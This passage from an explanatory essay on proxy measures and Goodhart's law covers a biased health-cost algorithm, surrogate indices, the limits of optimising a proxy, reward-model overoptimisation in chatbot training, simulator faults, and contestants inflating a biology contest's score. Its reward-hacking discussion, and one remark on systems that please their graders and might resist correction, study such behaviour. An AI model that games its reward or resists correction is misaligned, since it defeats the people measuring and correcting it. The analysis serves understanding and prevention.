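A proxy can also be wrong without any treatment acting on it. Many American health systems run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and they use software to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used product, which predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year on the assumption that sicker people cost more. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for its programme if their scores were in the top 3%.

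Outside researchers can rarely examine commercial software this way. This team had the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, along with their medical records and insurance claims, so it could compare the proxy with separate evidence of health. At the threshold for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

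Checking only the software's cost predictions would have revealed almost no bias, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. The bias came from using costs to stand in for health. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs a year, probably for reasons that include poorer access to care and less trust in doctors. The researchers estimated that giving equally sick patients an equal chance of selection would have raised the Black share of those selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

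They then trained three new models on the same kinds of data, changing only the label (the quantity that a model learns to predict). With total costs as the label, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black. The share rose to 21.0% with avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, and to 26.7% with active chronic conditions. Each model predicted the other models' labels reasonably well, so comparing overall accuracy would have revealed little of how much the choice of label mattered.

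The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted costs reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

That is a large improvement from changing one column of data, though some of it was to be expected because the new label partly predicted the measure the researchers used to assess bias. The new label is a better proxy, but the result doesn't show that the programme now reaches the patients it would help most. The hospital assumes that the sickest patients benefit most, and testing this would require an experiment.

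### Combining several short-term measures

A single measure often misses one of the ways an action affects the outcome. In work that began circulating in 2019, Athey and colleagues proposed combining several short-term measures into a *surrogate index*, a prediction of the long-term outcome. Analysts fit the prediction on past data that include both the measures and the outcome. Then they run a short experiment, predict each participant's long-term outcome, and compare the average predictions for the treated and untreated groups.

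Suppose the delivery firm finds in its records that a customer's orders over a year are roughly

2 + 8 × (orders in the first month) − 3 × (complaints in the first month).

In a one-month experiment, a new delivery plan raises first-month orders from 1.00 to 1.05 per customer and complaints from 0.10 to 0.20. The index predicts a gain of 8 × 0.05 − 3 × 0.10, or 0.1 orders per customer a year. Without the rise in complaints, it would predict 0.4.

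*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes the assumptions behind an index of this kind. First, nothing unmeasured should influence both the short-term measures and the outcome. A customer with a large family orders more every month, so some of that 8 reflects the family and not any effect of early orders. Second, the short-term measures must carry the whole long-term effect, which is Prentice's requirement again. The index would miss a rise in doorstep thefts that began in the third month. Third, the relationship in the old data has to hold in the new experiment. It wouldn't if the new plan came with a first-month discount, because customers would order early for a different reason.

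The paper draws on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, many of whom doubted that these assumptions hold on their platforms. In a 21-month experiment with advertising on Pandora, an internet radio service, estimates from non-experimental data were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign. An index can also look more certain than it is, because its margin of error doesn't cover the chance that the assumptions are false.

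Even so, short-term measures can lead to good decisions. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined 1,098 variants of Netflix's recommendation algorithms. The company had compared each variant with the existing version on randomly chosen members. The researchers predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from the first 14 days of data on the same measure. The prediction and the 63-day result led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

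That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of variants had no clear effect even after 63 days. A rule that called every variant inconclusive would have been right just as often. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days, which guarantees some agreement. The results for launches are more informative. Of the variants that the index would have launched, 79% also passed at 63 days, and they made up 65% of all the variants that passed. None of the variants it would have launched was significantly harmful at 63 days.

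Missing a third of the good variants may be acceptable if shorter tests let a company run many more of them. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more two-week tests to make up for the misses, while the shorter cycle could allow up to four times as many. This assumes that extra tests need few extra resources and that the company has enough good ideas to test.

The workshop participants agreed that short-term and long-term effects rarely have opposite signs. Microsoft had looked for an experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the other direction, and found none. But the participants named some exceptions, including changes to content quality. When Facebook switched off parts of its ranking that penalised clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active by most measures after one month but less active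 after two years. After YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks but rose above that of the comparison group within three months.

An AI system that searches for engaging content could easily be one of these exceptions. The general record may also be too favourable, because companies usually stop bad experiments early and so have less evidence about harmful changes. The long-term outcome in nearly all this work is continued use or revenue, and heavy viewing in one month may predict heavy viewing in the next very well even if no viewer is glad to have watched so much.

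### Testing a proxy on past data

The delivery firm could test parcels per hour as a measure before giving it to the planner. It would need a list of past changes, such as new routes or different vans, with the effect of each on parcels per hour and on how many customers still ordered a year later. Comparing fast depots with slow ones wouldn't be enough, because good management may make a depot both fast and popular. Relying on that comparison would repeat the mistake of judging a surrogate by differences between patients when the decision is about treatments.

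*Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) describes similar work at Netflix. Researchers chose 123 past experiments that resembled the ones they expected to run, and estimated what the company would have gained by following an old proxy or a new one. The estimated gain was larger with the new proxy, which Netflix had since calculated for 257 tests.

Besides checking the overall correlation, the firm should count how often parcels per hour would have led it to adopt a change that lost customers, since that error may do much more harm than missing a good change. It should also repeat the comparison separately for city flats and villages, because a proxy can work on average but fail for a minority, as health costs did. *PROXIMA* (2026) offers a method for scoring an existing proxy's reliability and searching for the groups in which it fails.

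Chance can produce a convincing correlation between a change's effects on the proxy and on the outcome if both are measured on the same customers. A trial group that happens to include many keen customers will order more in the first month and more over the year, even if the change did nothing. Sigerson and colleagues describe a test in which analysts shuffle the records of who received the change, which removes any real effect, and check whether the correlation remains. If it does, they can use half of the customers to measure the effect on the proxy and the other half to measure the effect on the outcome.

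The firm also has to compare past changes with those the planner will try. If no earlier change moved parcels per hour by more than 5%, the records are poor evidence about a plan predicted to change it by 20%, and a strong search will tend to produce such plans. The kind of change matters too. One workshop participant described a platform where engagement at 7 days had predicted engagement at 60 days. A team could raise the 7-day number by sending everyone a notification every seventh day, but the old relationship would no longer apply. The firm should record the kinds and sizes of change for which it tested the proxy, and test it again when the planner goes beyond them.

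### When there are no past outcomes

The school probably has no record of how well pupils taught by different methods could read at eleven. It may have old reading speeds and later test results for the same children, but these show only that fast readers tend to become good readers, not that teaching for speed would make children better readers.

It can start collecting the evidence now by randomly assigning classes to two schemes and following the pupils until they are eleven. According to the workshop participants, a few long experiments are enough to evaluate a proxy, but building one from experiments alone takes many more. They concluded that nothing fully replaces a well-run long-term experiment.

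While it waits for the outcome, the school could measure an early version of it, for example by asking seven-year-olds what a passage was about instead of timing their reading. The workshop participants found this simple approach hard to improve on, except where the outcome is rare or has no obvious short-term version, as with holiday bookings. The school should also directly measure the most likely kinds of harm, such as lost time in mathematics or children who stop choosing to read.

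It can also limit what the proxy decides. It could use reading speed to rule out poor schemes and pick three or four for a longer trial, but not to choose the winner. American drug regulation works similarly. As Buyse and colleagues report, the Food and Drug Administration accepts the absence of cancer at surgery as grounds for provisional approval of a breast cancer drug, but requires evidence of long-term benefit before full approval.

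The amount of evidence needed depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Moskowitz suggests optimising against the cheapest and fastest measure whose link to the purpose is supported well enough for the stakes. A school can reasonably try a scheme on weak evidence if teachers can drop it next term. Encainide and flecainide needed a trial that counted deaths, with an independent board that could stop it early.

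## How hard a proxy can be optimised before it fails

Parcels per hour might be a perfectly good way to choose among five delivery plans and a terrible way to choose among a million. How far it can be trusted depends on the errors in the score, and in simple cases anyone can calculate it. Write

*M* = *G* + error,

where *G* is the target outcome and *M* is the proxy. For the delivery firm, *G* is customer satisfaction and *M* is parcels per hour, rescaled to the same units.

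### The best of *n* candidates

We assume for now that *G* and the error are independent and that both follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. We measure everything in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. About one candidate in six is more than one standard deviation above average, and about one in 44 is more than two above.

Let *ρ* be the proxy's predictive validity, its correlation with *G* across candidates. In the normal case, candidates that score *m* standard deviations above average have a true value that averages *ρm*. A search keeps the candidate with the highest score, so

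expected true value of the winner = *ρ* × expected highest of *n* normal draws.

| Candidates | Winner's expected score | True value if *ρ* = 0.5 | True value if *ρ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 2.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 2.43 | 2.92 |

When a proxy has a correlation of 0.5 with true value, the top plan of 10,000 scores 3.85 standard deviations above average, but its true value is only about 1.93 above. This gap appears even if nobody games the proxy, because a very high score usually reflects both merit and luck, and the search selects for both. More searching still helps, but less and less, because the highest of *n* draws grows only about as fast as √(2 ln *n*). Going from 10,000 candidates to a million adds half a standard deviation of true value.

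Improving the proxy helps more than searching more candidates. With 10,000 candidates, a proxy that has a correlation of 0.6 with true value gives an expected true value of 2.31. The firm would have to search about 300,000 candidates, or 30 times as many, to get the same result from the old proxy.

### Why cheaper screening didn't bring more drugs

Between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold, even though research tools got much better. In the 1980s and 1990s alone, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. Scannell and Bosley (2016) argued in *When Quality Beats Quantity* that a small loss of predictive validity could have cancelled out gains of this size. They modelled each drug candidate as a draw from a two-variable normal distribution of laboratory result and usefulness in patients,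 with predictive validity as the correlation between the two. When good candidates are rare, raising that correlation by 0.1 often improves the odds of picking one more than testing ten times as many candidates does.

Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, consider a case where one compound in 1,000 is good enough to help patients. If a company can test 10,000 compounds, raising the correlation between test results and benefit to patients from 0.4 to 0.5 doubles the chance that the compound it chooses is good enough, from 5% to 10%. To get the same improvement just by testing more compounds, it would need to test about 40 times as many.

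Validity might have fallen because companies had less use for the best tests once those tests had produced good drugs. Good laboratory models of stomach acid, for example, led to safe, effective drugs that became cheap generics, which left companies little reason to look for more. Poor models stayed in use because the diseases they represented remained uncured. Companies also moved to faster tests that bore less resemblance to a sick person.

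Antibacterial drug discovery is a clear example. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested probably no more than several hundred dyes on infected mice and found the first sulfa drug. Some 65 years later GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 screening campaigns, each testing up to 500,000 compounds against isolated bacterial proteins. It found five leads and no broad-spectrum drug worth taking into trials. A compound that blocks an isolated protein may never accumulate inside a living bacterium, but any compound that cured Domagk's mice had already done that. If his test had a correlation of 0.8 with true value and the modern ones 0.2, the selection formula gives an expected true value of 2.2 for the best of 200 compounds and 1.1 for the best of ten million.

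Nobody measured those two correlations, so they are only illustrative. Companies rarely learn a test's validity, because they give patients only the compounds that passed it. The model therefore shows only that a modest fall in validity could explain the decline, not that it did. GlaxoSmithKline also had a harder goal than Domagk, because it wanted drugs that work against many kinds of bacteria. But the industry found plenty of such drugs between the 1940s and the 1960s with tests much like his, which makes the harder goal a less convincing explanation for the decline.

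### One faulty candidate in a thousand

Many scores have errors that don't follow a bell curve. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits the simulator fault that counts a parcel as delivered whenever the van passes within fifty metres. Exploiting the fault adds 10 standard deviations to a plan's score and is unrelated to the plan's true value. Apart from this error, the correlation between score and true value is still 0.5.

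If no candidate is faulty, the winner is as good as before. If exactly one is faulty, it wins, and its expected true value is zero, the average for all plans. With 100 candidates there is a 90% chance that none is faulty, so the winner's expected true value is about 0.90 × 1.25, or 1.1. With 1,000 candidates that chance is only 37%, which contributes 0.37 × 1.62, or 0.60. Cases with several faulty plans add another 0.09, because the best-scoring of them is somewhat better than average. The winner's expected true value is then about 0.7.

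| Candidates | True value, no faults | True value, one in 1,000 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0.68 |
| 2,500 | 1.75 | 0.44 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0.75 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.43 | 1.62 |

The low point comes at around 2,500 candidates. Beyond that, the search nearly always finds several faulty plans and chooses among them by the rest of the score, which is still informative. In effect it is searching only the faulty plans, a thousandth of the candidates, so a million candidates with some faulty plans among them give the same 1.62 as a thousand with none.

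The recovery also depends on the faulty plans being average. If they were three standard deviations worse than average, because customers never got their parcels, the best of a million would have an expected true value of about −1.4.

A test on past data could easily miss these faults. They lower the overall correlation only from 0.50 to 0.48, and a sample of 200 past plans has an 82% chance of containing no faulty plan.

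### Benign, weak and strong failure

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models optimisation pressure growing without limit by keeping only the candidates that score above a threshold and raising that threshold indefinitely. The outcome depends largely on whether the proxy's error has a heavy tail, as financial returns do and the normal distribution doesn't. In a heavy tail, the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve.

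| Case | As the threshold rises | Conditions studied |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The score stops ranking the survivors, but their true value keeps rising | *G* and the error are jointly normal, with or without correlation between them, and *G* varies more than the error |
| Weak | The expected true value stays below some level short of its maximum | *G* has a light tail and the error has a heavy one, independent of *G* |
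| Strong | The expected true value falls to its minimum | *G* has a light tail, the error has a heavy one, and the largest errors tend to go with the worst candidates |

In the benign case, the expected true value of candidates above a high threshold *m* is about

*m* × [Var(*G*) + Cov(*G*, error)] / Var(*M*).

The delivery example doesn't meet the stated condition on variances, because with independent errors, a correlation of 0.5 means that the error has three times the variance of *G*. But the condition is stricter than necessary. With normal distributions, the fraction is positive whenever the score and the target are positively correlated, and here it is a quarter. The score still loses ranking power among the top 1% of plans, where its correlation with true value drops from 0.5 to about 0.18.

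For the weak case, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, the expected true value of the selected candidates returns to the ordinary average as selection gets harder. An extreme score then almost always comes from a huge error, so a very hard search does no better than picking at random.

Majka and El-Mhamdi demonstrate the strong case with one constructed example, in which a large error is likely only when *G* is small. In that example, the damage comes faster when the error's tail is lighter, so one can't judge the danger from the tail alone.

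Light tails aren't enough for safety either. Kwa and colleagues give an example where the score is right on average at every level of quality, but has errors only for mediocre candidates, those within one standard deviation of average. A search for extreme scores therefore finds mediocre candidates with large upward errors instead of excellent ones, which are scored exactly. The winner's true value is then at most one standard deviation above average.

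These results all concern the limit. The fault in one plan per thousand is benign by this definition because true value eventually keeps rising, but that does little to help a firm that stops at 2,500 candidates.

### Attributes that the score leaves out

A score can fail even if it perfectly measures everything it covers. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a world where people value several attributes but the proxy includes only some of them. Because resources are limited, the optimiser can eventually raise the included attributes only by taking resources from the others.

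Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its total value is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Five units of each gives a total of 20. If the score covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't go below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 units of each measured attribute and none of the others, for a total of 14.1. If revenue and engagement started low, the system might well have raised the total at first.

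Their main theorem is that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually lowers total value below any given level if certain conditions hold. People must always want more of each attribute, and the resource limits must apply to all attributes. Moving far enough in any direction must be either impossible or bad, which tends to be true when each extra unit of an attribute is worth less or takes more resources. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall very low, because the loss is bounded if every omitted attribute has a tolerable minimum.

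This fits the example of the skipped doorbell better than the random-error model does. Measuring parcels per hour more accurately wouldn't help, because the score would still leave out the wait at the door.

### What happened with reward models

Engineers ran into these problems when they began training chatbots on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and engineers use the comparisons to train a *reward model* that predicts which answer people would prefer. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

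Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how hard a proxy can be optimised before it fails. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the smaller models and tracked how the large model's score changed.

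They measured optimisation pressure by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimised system *P* and the original *Q*:

KL = Σ *P*(*x*) log[*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)].

It is zero if every answer is as likely as before, and it grows as the system favours answers it used to give rarely. For the best of *n* answers it is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for 1,000 answers and 10 for 60,000. Writing *d* for its square root, they found that the true score followed

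*d*(*α* − *βd*) for the best of *n*, and *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The *α* term is roughly what the normal model predicts, since the highest of *n* draws also grows as √log *n*. The *β* term is the additional failure, which the team attributed mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. The true score rose to a peak, at *d* = *α*/(2*β*) for best-of-*n*, and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Larger reward models and more data delayed the fall. The team fitted the best-of-*n* formula to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

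The same rise and fall later appeared with newer kinds of score. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model was trained on medical questions and rewarded according to rubrics, which are written lists of grading criteria. Its true score, measured on a separate and harder medical test, peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

But a fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other possible curves, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery. If a score is too high by the same amount for every answer, for instance, the error doesn't change which answer scores highest. Kwa and colleagues sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. They suspect that the falls in Gao's experiments happened because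 the reward model's errors weren't independent of quality, and the answers it overrated most tended to be bad.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of human feedback to the picture. If *D* is the number of comparisons and *K* the KL divergence allowed, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log *D*, *K*).

The reason is that *D* comparisons involve at most 2*D* different answers and give no information about any others, so nobody can expect to do better than the best of 2*D* draws. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the square-root-of-log formula accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

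More of the same data therefore improves a proxy only slightly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only about 17%. The result also suggests a very rough rule for the best of *n*, that the number of answers searched should not be much larger than the number of relevant comparisons. As in the earlier experiments, a model supplied the labels instead of people, so none of these curves would show whether the labels differ from what people want.

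### The remedies and what they assume

The delivery example gives a rough way to compare remedies. The figures below are calculated expected true values for a firm with 10,000 plans to choose from and a score that has a correlation of 0.5 with true value.

| Rule | No faults | One in 1,000 faulty | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top scorer | 1.93 | 0.75 | No large errors |
| Stop after 150 plans | 1.32 | 1.14 | Knowing roughly how rare the faults are |
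| Pick at random from the top 1% | 1.33 | 1.22 | Faults much rarer than one in 100, and none disastrous |
| Use two scores and judge each plan by the lower one | 2.3 | 2.3 | Two equally good scores with unrelated errors and faults |
| Measure the true value of the top ten and keep the best | 3.0 | 2.0 | Ten accurate true measurements |

**Stopping early** takes the fewest resources, and the best stopping point in this example is about 150 plans. That point is hard to find because the proxy score looks fine on both sides of it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes HedgeTune, a method for choosing how hard to optimise, but any such choice needs some evidence about true values. If there turn out to be no faults, stopping early also loses the firm about a third of the possible gain.

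Picking at random from the top 100 plans gives the firm about a 90% chance of avoiding a faulty one, because only about ten of them are faulty. If it picked from the top 0.1% instead, most of the ten plans would be faulty. The rule only protects against rare errors, and the remaining 10% risk would be unacceptable if a faulty plan could kill someone.

Developers routinely keep a chatbot close to its known behaviour during training, usually by penalising KL divergence. This assumes that the score is reliable near the starting point and that large errors are far away. Kwa and colleagues showed that when the errors are heavy-tailed, a system can get an arbitrarily high score with almost no divergence and no real benefit. Suppose the score overrates one rare answer by a million points. A system that gives that answer once in 10,000 times, and otherwise behaves normally, raises its average score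 by 100. Capping the score prevents this, but capping a trading system's score would also hide enormous losses.

Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up the penalty had the same effect as stopping early and gave no better true score at any given distance, though they warned that this might depend on the training settings. Staying close is also a drawback in fields where people search because they want something new. A drug company that considers only close relatives of existing drugs will avoid some bad surprises but will also miss most of the good ones.

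A pessimistic score penalises only the candidates the evaluator is uncertain about. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on typical answers. When the network predicted poorly, the answer was probably unusual, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. On a set of school mathematics problems, choosing answers by the reward model alone reached 79.3% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 71.5% with 512 answers to choose from. With the penalty, accuracy reached 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers.

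On a harder set of reasoning problems, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and from 18.5% to 11.0% with the penalty added. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer did best, at 22.1% with 512 answers. The method assumes that the score goes wrong on unusual answers and that the best answers look fairly ordinary. That seems reasonable for school mathematics, but much less so for a research problem where the right answer may look strange.

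Using two scores together looks very good in the table because their errors there are unrelated. Averaging them raises the correlation from 0.5 to 0.63, and taking the lower one also removes nearly all the faults, since only one plan in a million would have a fault in both. But two reward models trained on the same comparisons probably share many errors. Scannell and Bosley found that a second test can make decisions worse if it closely tracks the first and gives little information about the outcome. A second test that takes few resources to run and is wrong for different reasons may be more useful than a slightly better version of the first.

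Measuring true values does best in the table. With no faults, measuring ten finalists raises the expected true value from 1.93 to 3.0. To reach 3.0 using the score alone, the firm would have to search more than half a billion plans. Measuring helps because the finalists' true values still differ a lot, even though their scores are nearly useless for ranking them. If most of the finalists turn out to be ordinary, the firm also learns that something is wrong with its score. All this assumes that the firm can try ten plans at a reasonable price and measure customers' satisfaction accurately.

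New measurements can also improve the proxy itself. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a training run into *k* stages, with fresh human labels and a new reward model at each, would add *βd* log *k* to the final true score. Going from four stages to eight would add only as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation but brings smaller gains each time. Fresh labels don't reduce the ordinary loss from random error, which is part of the *α* term.

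For omitted attributes, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest holding them constant or regularly changing which attributes the score includes. The firm could set the time at every door to half a minute and let the planner optimise the rest. Holding attributes constant works only for those that somebody has thought of and can monitor. Changing the score works if people can tell which attributes currently matter most, if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and if it doesn't waste resources or obstruct the change. These conditions are hard to meet with a system that has learned to please whoever grades it.

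In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) doubt that technical remedies are enough for general-purpose AI. They argue that developers need a firm limit on how far they optimise such systems, because nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and the strong case is plausibly the default. The mathematics doesn't show that the strong case is the default, since Majka and El-Mhamdi established that case only for a particular kind of dependence between errors and true values. Gao's team did predict the course of a decline well beyond their data, but only after seeing true scores.

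The argument about the breaking point is harder to answer. In the delivery example, a firm that had only searched 100 plans at a time would have little reason to expect the proxy to fail at 1,000. It could find out by trying the larger search, checking the results with real customers, and then returning to a smaller search. But a developer whose system might resist correction might not be able to go back.

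## Simulating physical and biological systems

The firm can't try a million delivery plans on real streets, so it searches for plans in a simulator, and any fault in the simulator becomes a fault in the score. Physicists and engineers have been testing simulators for decades, using several checks that each catch faults the others miss.

### Four checks

Suppose a program calculates how far a dropped ball falls in small time steps, using the ball's speed at the start of each step. Without air, the ball should fall 4.91 metres in one second. With steps of a tenth of a second, the program gives 4.41 metres, and with steps half as long it gives 4.66. Halving the step halved the error, as the mathematics of this method predicts. If the error hadn't halved, the programmer would look for a bug.

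This checks that the code solves its equations, but the equations may be wrong. A program that leaves out air resistance will badly mispredict a feather's fall, however short its time steps are. The team can find such errors only by comparing predictions with new measurements. If they add air resistance and adjust it until the program matches twenty feathers, they have to test the program on a feather they didn't use for the adjustment.

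The team should then state the range in which they trust the program, for example compact objects falling less than ten metres. Finally, they should compare it with a trivial baseline. A weather model that predicts no better than assuming tomorrow will be like today is not useful, even if its predictions are fairly accurate.

Engineers call the first check verification and the second validation. In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, with Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, objected to both terms. They argued that verifying a model means establishing that it is true, which is possible only for a closed system, such as a formal proof. Natural systems are open. Hydrologists studying groundwater, for example, measure the rock at a few boreholes and infer the rest. Several models may fit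 the same measurements, and two errors in one model may cancel out until conditions change, so successful predictions only partly confirm a model.

This seems right, but some partially confirmed models have much more evidence behind them than others. A forecasting centre can test its model every day, but nobody can wait 10,000 years to see whether a nuclear waste site leaks.

### Why a search finds the errors

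Suppose a chemical reactor's true yield is 80 − 0.01*t*² per cent, where *t* is the number of degrees above 150°C. The best temperature is then 150°C, where the plant normally runs. The simulator omits a side reaction, so its prediction adds 0.2*t* to the true yield. This prediction is exactly right at 150°C, but an optimiser that maximises 80 + 0.2*t* − 0.01*t*² will choose 160°C, where the simulator predicts a yield of 81% and the plant will get 79%.

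If the simulator overstated the yield by five points at every temperature, its error at the plant's normal setting would be larger, but the optimiser would still choose 150°C. The exact yields matter more if the company is deciding whether the plant will make money.

Running a faulty simulator again doesn't help, because it makes the same error each time. Karl Sims, who bred virtual creatures in a simulated physical world, warned in *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994) that evolution would find any bug that leaked energy, even a rounding error. Roboticists often vary friction, weights and lighting at random during training, so that tricks that depend on one exact value stop working. This protects only against errors in the properties they vary.

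### Weather forecasts

A traditional weather model solves physical equations. An AI model learns from decades of past weather to predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Researchers score both by comparing forecasts of temperature, wind and pressure with what happened at points around the globe. The usual measure is root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error. In *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023), Remi Lam and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that their AI model, GraphCast, beat the leading European physical model on 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and forecast length.

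Squared error rewards vague forecasts, though. Suppose a storm of strength 10 will hit either town A or town B, with equal probability. A forecaster who picks one town has a total squared error of 0 if right and 200 if wrong, or 100 on average. Forecasting a storm of strength 5 in both towns gives a total of 50 every time, even though that outcome is impossible.

Forecasters therefore also score sets of possible forecasts, using the continuous ranked probability score:

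CRPS = E|*X* − *y*| − ½E|*X* − *X*′|.

Here *X* and *X*′ are independent draws from the forecasts, *y* is what happened, and lower is better. For either town, the vague forecast scores 5. A set in which half the forecasts put the full storm in A and half put it in B scores 2.5. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, produces sets of this kind. Its developers reported in 2024 that it beat the European centre's own set on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. In February 2025, the centre began running its own AI model alongside its physical one.

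Ordinary weather dominates these averages. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case by removing all Category 3 to 5 cyclones from an AI model's training data and then having it forecast Category 5 storms. The model underestimated their strength. When they removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, the model still had some skill there, apparently because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere.

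*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2025) compared several AI models with the European physical model on record heat, cold and wind. The physical model did better, and the AI models' errors were larger when the weather broke the record by more. Newer AI models may have narrowed the gap, but forecasters need to score record-breaking days separately to find out, because an average over ordinary days can't show it.

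### Robots

Testing a robot in the real world is slow because someone has to put the objects back after every attempt. Researchers have therefore measured how well success in a simulator predicts success on a real robot. In *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (2024), Li, Hsu and colleagues ran the same control programs in both settings, on tasks such as picking up a can and opening a drawer. They reduced the differences between the two by placing a photograph of the real scene behind the simulated objects and tuning the simulated arm to move like the real one. The correlation between simulated and real success rates averaged about 0.92 over three kinds of task.

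They also measured how much the simulator's ranking mistakes reduce real success. Suppose three programs succeed 80%, 75% and 40% of the time in reality, and 50%, 55% and 20% of the time in the simulator. The simulator is wrong by at least 20 points for every program, but its only ranking mistake is to swap the first two. Someone who picks its top-ranked program therefore gets a real success rate of 75% instead of 80%.

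Later studies extended this to harder settings. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) found correlations above 0.9 between simulated and real performance on tasks that included packing a plush toy and routing a rope. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) used a video-generating model as the simulator and compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight control programs. The model predicted the programs' relative performance well.

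These correlations are encouraging, but a high correlation is easier to get when the programs differ a lot. The 2024 study included one program from the start of its training, which almost any simulator would rank low. Its programs had also learned from real robots, so they had no chance to learn to exploit the simulator's faults. The correlation could be much lower for programs trained inside the simulator, which would have that chance.

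### The first Virtual Cell Challenge

The virtual cell is a harder case because checking a prediction of a cell's RNA takes a laboratory experiment and biologists disagree about what a good prediction is.

The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, held a public contest in 2025 to see whether a model could substitute for such an experiment. Its scientists reduced the activity of 300 genes, one at a time, in human embryonic stem cells and measured the RNA of about 300,000 cells. Contestants received the results for 150 genes and could test their predictions for another 50 on a public leaderboard. The final ranking used the remaining 100. According to the institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, more than 1,200 teams submitted results.

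The contest had three scores:

- **Mean absolute error** is the average gap between predicted and measured activity across about 18,000 genes.
- **The perturbation discrimination score** measures whether the predicted response to turning down a gene is closer to the real response for that gene than to the real responses for other genes. A perfect match scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5.
- **The differential expression score** is roughly the share of the genes that really changed which the model also predicted would change.

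Arc compared each score with a baseline that always predicts the average response in the training data. Matching the baseline or doing worse earned 0, and a perfect result earned 1. The overall score was the average of these three scores.

The scores didn't carry equal weight in practice. Notes by the contestant lcmchris, in *virtual cell challenge*, list baselines of 0.514 for discrimination and 0.106 for differential expression. A rise of 0.1 was therefore worth 0.1/(1 − 0.514), or 0.21, in discrimination, but only 0.11 in differential expression. The second-placed team designed its model with this in mind.

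### How bigger predictions won points

Contestants found that they could raise the discrimination score by multiplying all their predictions by a large number. A made-up example with two genes shows why. A model predicts that gene A will rise by 1 and gene B by 3. The contest measures distance as the sum of the absolute differences.

| Measured response | Gene A | Gene B | Distance from prediction (1, 3) | Distance from tripled prediction (3, 9) |
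|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right one | 3 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| A wrong, weaker one | 0 | 1 | 3 | 11 |

The original prediction is closer to the wrong response. The tripled one is closer to the right response, although its error has doubled.

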